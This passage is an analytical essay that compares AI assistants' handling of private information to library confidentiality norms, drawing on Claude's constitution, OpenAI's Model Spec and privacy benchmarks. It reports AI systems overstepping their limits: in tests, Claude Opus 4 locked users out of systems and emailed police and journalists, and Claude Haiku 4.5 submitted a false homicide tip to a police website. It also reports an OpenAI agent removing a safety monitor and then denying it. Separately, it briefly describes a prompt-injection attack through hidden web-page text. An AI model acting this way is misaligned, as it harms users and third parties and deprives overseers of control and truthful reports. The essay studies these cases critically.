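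This removes part of Hauptman's problem. Claude can refuse to give bomb-making instructions, or explain the history of cordite, without deciding whether the person asking is a bomber. A user's stated wish to hurt somebody can still rule out help that Claude would otherwise give, but Askell and colleagues warn against assuming bad intent on thin evidence.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), illustrated the point about intent with shoelaces. The model should explain how to tie them, but not to a user who says he wants to tie them so he can rob old people. Refusing protects nobody, since the user can presumably tie his shoes without help. But the example does base suspicion on what the user has said, not on the subject he asked about.

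OpenAI has since revised the document, and on 29 October 2026 it published a reorganised version, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version includes a section on what the model, now called GPT, may do with past chats, memories, files and tool results. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article from a German site for IT professionals, sets out the main rules. GPT should not use or mention information "merely because it is available", and should weigh its usefulness against the risk that it is out of date, misunderstood or about to reach the wrong audience. GPT should also distinguish what the user said from what it has inferred, and answer fully and correctly when users ask how it used what it knows about them.

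The section adopts contextual integrity by name. In its example, a user once told GPT that she was pregnant, and GPT must not reveal this when it drafts a message to her colleagues.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach the model little about difficult cases. The pregnancy example seems to be one of these. It would be harder if the user asked GPT to draft a request to her manager for lighter duties. Her pregnancy would be her best argument, but she may not have told anyone at work. GPT should ask her, in a single sentence, before including it.

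Mowshowitz also notes a change of emphasis in OpenAI's "root" rules, which neither users nor businesses building on its models can override. OpenAI now says these rules are partly meant to prevent the exposure of private personal information. In the same update, it moved the rule about controlling the side effects of the model's actions down to a level that users can override.

The two companies also limit whom a model may contact. Askell and colleagues think that Claude could in principle be right to report severe wrongdoing to outside authorities after trying everything else. But they think that its judgement is not yet good enough, that mistakes would do serious harm, and that society has no arrangements for such reports. Claude should therefore all but rule out unauthorised reporting for now. It may raise its concern in the conversation, suggest an alternative, ask for authorisation or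 refuse to continue. It may also report problems through a channel given to it by someone with the authority to do so.

OpenAI objects more generally to models acting on their own view of the public good. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but that it doesn't want models to pursue that goal autonomously. It gives intellectual freedom as one reason. According to Mowshowitz, the October 2026 version of the Model Spec instructs GPT to flag evidence of misaligned AI or compromised oversight. That duty concerns the conduct of AI systems, and reading it as permission to inform on users would be a stretch.

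These documents describe how the companies want their assistants to behave. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

### Tests of discretion

*Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models keep information in its proper setting. In one task, the model had to write up a meeting at which colleagues had planned a surprise party before the guest of honour joined the call. The notes had to be useful to her without spoiling the surprise. Across the tasks, GPT-4 revealed private information 39 per cent of the time, and the ChatGPT model of the day 57 per cent of the time, in situations where people would not have.

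A model may also answer questions about privacy correctly and still leak private information when it acts, so its answers are poor evidence of how it will behave. In *PrivacyLens*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2024) asked models whether particular disclosures were acceptable, then had them carry out tasks as agents in the same situations. Models that had answered well often leaked the information when they wrote an email or post. Even when instructed to protect privacy, GPT-4 leaked information in about 26 per cent of cases and Llama-3-70B in about 39 per cent.

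*CIMemories* (2025) is the test closest to an assistant with a memory. It invented users with more than 100 remembered facts each and gave models tasks where some of the facts were appropriate to share and others were not. The worst result was a violation rate of 69 per cent. GPT-5's rate rose from 0.1 per cent after one task to 9.6 per cent over 40 tasks, and to 25.1 per cent when the researchers ran the same prompt five times. It leaked different facts on different runs, so the total number leaked kept growing. Telling models to be careful did not solve the problem, because they tended to share everything or nothing.

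A small error rate adds up in ordinary use too. If each message an assistant drafts has a probability p of revealing something it shouldn't, and the slips are independent, then

chance of at least one slip in n messages = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an assistant writes 20 drafts a week and each has a one in 1,000 chance of a slip, the chance of at least one slip within a year is about 65 per cent. A librarian with the same error rate would seem very reliable, but few librarians write a thousand letters a year for one reader.

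OpenAI has released several newer models since GPT-5, so these results are better evidence of how leaks accumulate than of how often today's models leak. The scores also depend on who decides what counts as a leak. *Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models* (2025), a position paper, cautions that the theory is much harder to apply than it looks. A test that labels all health facts as secret would penalise an assistant for telling a surgeon about an allergy.

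### A health question on a shared tablet

Suppose the woman asks the assistant about hormone replacement therapy some months after her question about the lump, while her teenage son sits beside her. A discreet assistant would leave the lump out of its answer unless she brought it up, just as a librarian who recognised her would not call across the desk to ask about the cancer book she borrowed.

The objection is that silence could hurt her. Doctors generally avoid this therapy for women who have or may have breast cancer. An assistant that knew about the lump and still recommended the therapy would be worse than one with no memory.

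The assistant can protect her health without exposing her by asking what a pharmacist would ask anyone, such as whether she has ever had a breast lump or a blood clot. This works only if it asks every user who raises the subject. If it asked only those whose chats mentioned a lump, the son could infer from the question that she had mentioned one.

The harder problem is that the assistant cannot tell who is typing. If the mother and son share an account, he could ask it what health problems "I" have mentioned, and it would have no reason to refuse. The app could require a fingerprint or passcode before it brings up medical memories. This would slightly annoy her whenever she wanted her own records, but that would be much better than her son learning about the lump from a tablet.

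### Parents and employers

A father might ask the assistant what his daughter has been talking to it about. Some American states let parents see a young child's library records and others give the child a say, so there is no single library norm. If the daughter is 16, an assistant following library practice would refuse and suggest that he ask her.

Parents can reply that they are responsible for their children's safety, and that an assistant is more like a stranger who chats with their daughter every night than like a shelf of books. This objection is strong when the child is nine and fair when a teenager is in danger. When OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, parents could link a teenager's account, set quiet hours and switch off memory, but they couldn't read the conversations. OpenAI also planned to alert parents if its reviewers saw signs of serious danger. This arrangement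 is close to what a sensible school librarian would do. The child should know about it from the start so that she doesn't mistakenly believe she is confiding in private.

An employer often has a legal right to the chats on its work accounts. Under Claude's constitution, a business that deploys Claude may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn Claude against their basic interests, for instance through illegal data collection. Many requests for information about employees would still be lawful. If a manager asks the company's assistant which team members seem to be thinking of leaving, the assistant should decline and explain that any investigation has to go through the company's administrators under its published policy.

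An assistant's refusal to search employees' chats for a manager is useful even though the company can export the same chats and read them. Reading takes time, so people normally do it only when there is a particular problem, such as a leaked trade secret. An assistant could search every employee's conversations for signs of pregnancy, illness or discontent in a few seconds. If it refuses, such a search takes enough work that an employer needs a reason to do it. Refusing also stops the assistant from accusing people on the basis of a guess.

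### Searches and web pages

An assistant that can use tools may reveal private information about a user even if nobody asks about her. Suppose the woman has now been diagnosed with cancer and asks an agent to find a support group near her home. The agent has her name, her address, the type of cancer and the fact that she has not told her employer. If it types all this into a search engine, another company receives it.

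A librarian who telephones another library for help describes the question without identifying the reader who asked it. An assistant can do the same by searching for breast cancer support groups in the user's city, then choosing among the results itself using her private details. That keeps her address and employer out of the query, although the search still reveals that somebody is interested in the disease.

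The best objection to vague queries is that they may miss what the user needs. If she has a rare mutation, a search that leaves it out could return only general advice. The agent should then include the mutation but still omit her name, which the search doesn't need. If even the necessary facts might identify her, the agent should show her the query and let her decide whether to send it.

Somebody may also try to extract the details deliberately. In an attack called prompt injection, a web page can contain hidden text instructing an agent to send its user's records to an address. Under OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, text from web pages and tools has no authority by default, so the model should treat such an instruction as information, not a command. The new version also bars GPT from getting around a restriction by delegating the forbidden act. However, providers cannot depend on the model alone.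 *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) describes always-on agents that work across whichever apps the user connects, with a separate check before they act, which is a sensible precaution because such an agent could leak a diagnosis while its user is asleep.

Assistants built into a web browser can collect even more, because they can see pages that the user never asked about. In *Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025), Yash Vekaria and colleagues tested ten popular AI browser assistants and found that several sent the full content of pages to the assistant's servers, and that one collected what users typed into forms on health and tax sites. In October 2025 the EFF technologist Lena Cohen tried OpenAI's new Atlas browser for the Washington Post. Atlas stored a memory about reproductive health services from Planned Parenthood, along with the name of a real doctor.

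An assistant that records the web pages a user visits is the closest digital equivalent to a librarian who follows a reader between the shelves and takes notes. Under the library norm, the assistant would look at a page only when the user asks about it, and forget it afterwards. The objection is that people install these assistants so that they can ask for "that article I read last week" without having saved it. A history kept on the user's own computer would let her find the article again without giving the provider a copy. Medical, banking and legal sites should stay out of the history unless she adds them, though someone will have to maintain a list of such sites, and it will never be complete.

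### When a user asks whether the chat is confidential

A librarian can answer this question with a promise because she knows the library's rules and belongs to a profession that enforces them. An assistant can't promise anything on the provider's behalf, and it may not know whether the user has opted out of having their conversations used for training or whether the account belongs to an employer.

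KIberblick reports that under the new Model Spec, GPT must not claim to have stored, deleted or forgotten something unless it knows it has. OpenAI had already added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). An honest assistant should tell the user, before they confide anything more, that the provider keeps a copy of the conversation, that its staff may read it in some cases, that a court can demand it, and that the user can check particular settings.

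The best objection to such a warning is that some users will stop when they read it. A teenager about to reveal abuse may close the app and tell nobody if she learns that courts or staff might read her messages. The assistant can reduce this risk by keeping the warning to a sentence or two and naming a helpline with clearer confidentiality rules. But it should not falsely reassure her, because if she later finds out that strangers read what she wrote, she may not trust the next person who offers to help either.

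Even a truthful assistant may be wrong about what it has done. According to Constantin, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Users should therefore have a page, generated from the database, that shows what the service has stored, so that they don't have to rely on asking the model.

### Documents that suggest a crime

Suppose a company asks an agent to reconcile its accounts, and the agent finds payments that look like bribes to a customs officer. It could refuse to go on, tell the employee who gave it the task, or contact the police.

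Under the American Library Association's guidance, library staff may report illegal behaviour they observe but should not draw conclusions from what people read. Company accounts are neither reading matter nor behaviour the agent has witnessed, so the guidance doesn't settle which option the agent should choose. The closest equivalent to library practice is to tell the employee that the payments look like bribes and decline to disguise them in the books. The obvious objection is that the employee may be the one paying the bribes.

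Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic tested it in invented workplaces where somebody was doing something seriously wrong. Researchers gave the model access to email and a command line, and told it to take initiative or act boldly. It frequently did so. In some tests it locked users out of computer systems or sent mass emails to journalists and the police. In one, it worked for a fictional drug company, concluded that managers planned to falsify safety data from a clinical trial, and tried to alert the Food and Drug Administration.

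News of the tests led many people to believe that Claude would inform on its users. Anthropic replied that ordinary users would not encounter this behaviour, because it required unusual instructions and unusually free access to tools. The reply was reasonable in 2025, but agents with access to email and a command line have since become common.

In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested a range of models in scenarios with staged misconduct. How often the models reported it varied widely between model families. A line in the instructions about acting morally raised the rate substantially, while a more complicated task, or more tools and a detailed workflow, lowered it. None of these factors bears on whether a crime took place. A boss's tone may also sway a human bookkeeper, but one would hope the evidence matters more to her than her workload.

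### The Philadelphia tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model sent a false tip to a police website. Anthropic had told it to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send information about unsolved killings. Claude filled in the site's form and indicated that it might know something about one of the killings, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports.

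The police did not know about the false homicide tip until Anthropic notified them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). They then found it marked as spam in the website's records. It had never reached a detective. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour, and describes their real-world impact as minimal. The company is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

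The case is relevant because it involved the same tool that a reporting model would use, although Claude was not informing on a user and no private chat reached the police. Claude treated a real form as part of an exercise. In the drug company test a year earlier, Claude Opus 4 had treated an exercise as a real crime, and if its email could have left the test, the agency would have received a report of a fraud that never happened. A model that reports crimes has to tell exercises from real situations, and these models could not do so reliably. OpenAI's new rule that GPT should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when a task looks like a test, would help with the first mistake but not the second.

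### Whether models should report

The first argument for letting models report wrongdoing is that it could protect victims. If managers falsify trial data, patients may die, and the agent that checked the spreadsheets may be the only witness the company doesn't employ. A human employee in its place might have a moral duty to speak up. Askell and colleagues accept this, and acknowledge that under their rule Claude does less than an exemplary professional would. Companies could also come to prefer an agent to a human accountant because the agent wouldn't report them.

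Much of the case against an assistant reporting users itself concerns error. A model usually sees only some of the facts. What look like bribes in a company's accounts might be lawful fees with a bad label, and a bookkeeper could ask a colleague about them, while the agent has only the files. *Whistle Blowing Models*, an essay from the technical publisher O'Reilly, predicts that false positives would rise sharply and that the people harmed would include the curious and anyone who thinks differently. The calculation for reports by providers also applies here, except that no trained employee would read the conversation before the police did.

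Models also make mistakes differently from people, because millions of users may be talking to copies of the same model, and a document that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others. Someone who wanted to harm a rival could plant forged invoices where the rival's agent would find them and accuse the rival. The police could not cross-examine the agent, and nobody could discipline it for bad faith.

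Finally, people who have done nothing wrong, such as a novelist, a defence lawyer or a woman who wants to know whether her husband's tax return is legal, would have to wonder whether the assistant might contact somebody. Librarians resisted the FBI's request to watch their readers because they expected it to have this effect.

For now, the arguments against reporting are stronger, mainly because of what the tests found. They would weaken if models could recognise a staged crime and if their decisions to report depended on the evidence rather than the wording of their instructions. Researchers could measure both. These improvements would not reduce the worry about readers, so even a very accurate model should need more than a suspicion before it broke a confidence.

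A complete ban on telling anyone would go too far. A company can let its agents report to its compliance office or auditors, and tell staff that they can. The agent that found the suspicious payments could then raise them with someone other than the employee who may have made them. A person living alone could authorise an assistant in advance to call an ambulance if she describes symptoms of a stroke and stops replying. In both cases a person has chosen the recipient in advance, and the people affected can know about the arrangement.

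An assistant can also help a user who wants to make a report herself. If a nurse or a clerk at the drug company finds the falsified data, the assistant can explain which agency handles such complaints, how the law protects her and which documents to keep. Librarians have always answered questions like these. But if everyone with access to a company's accounts is part of the fraud and nobody set up a reporting line, an agent that doesn't report it will sometimes let a crime continue, and investigators will have to find it as they did before companies had agents.
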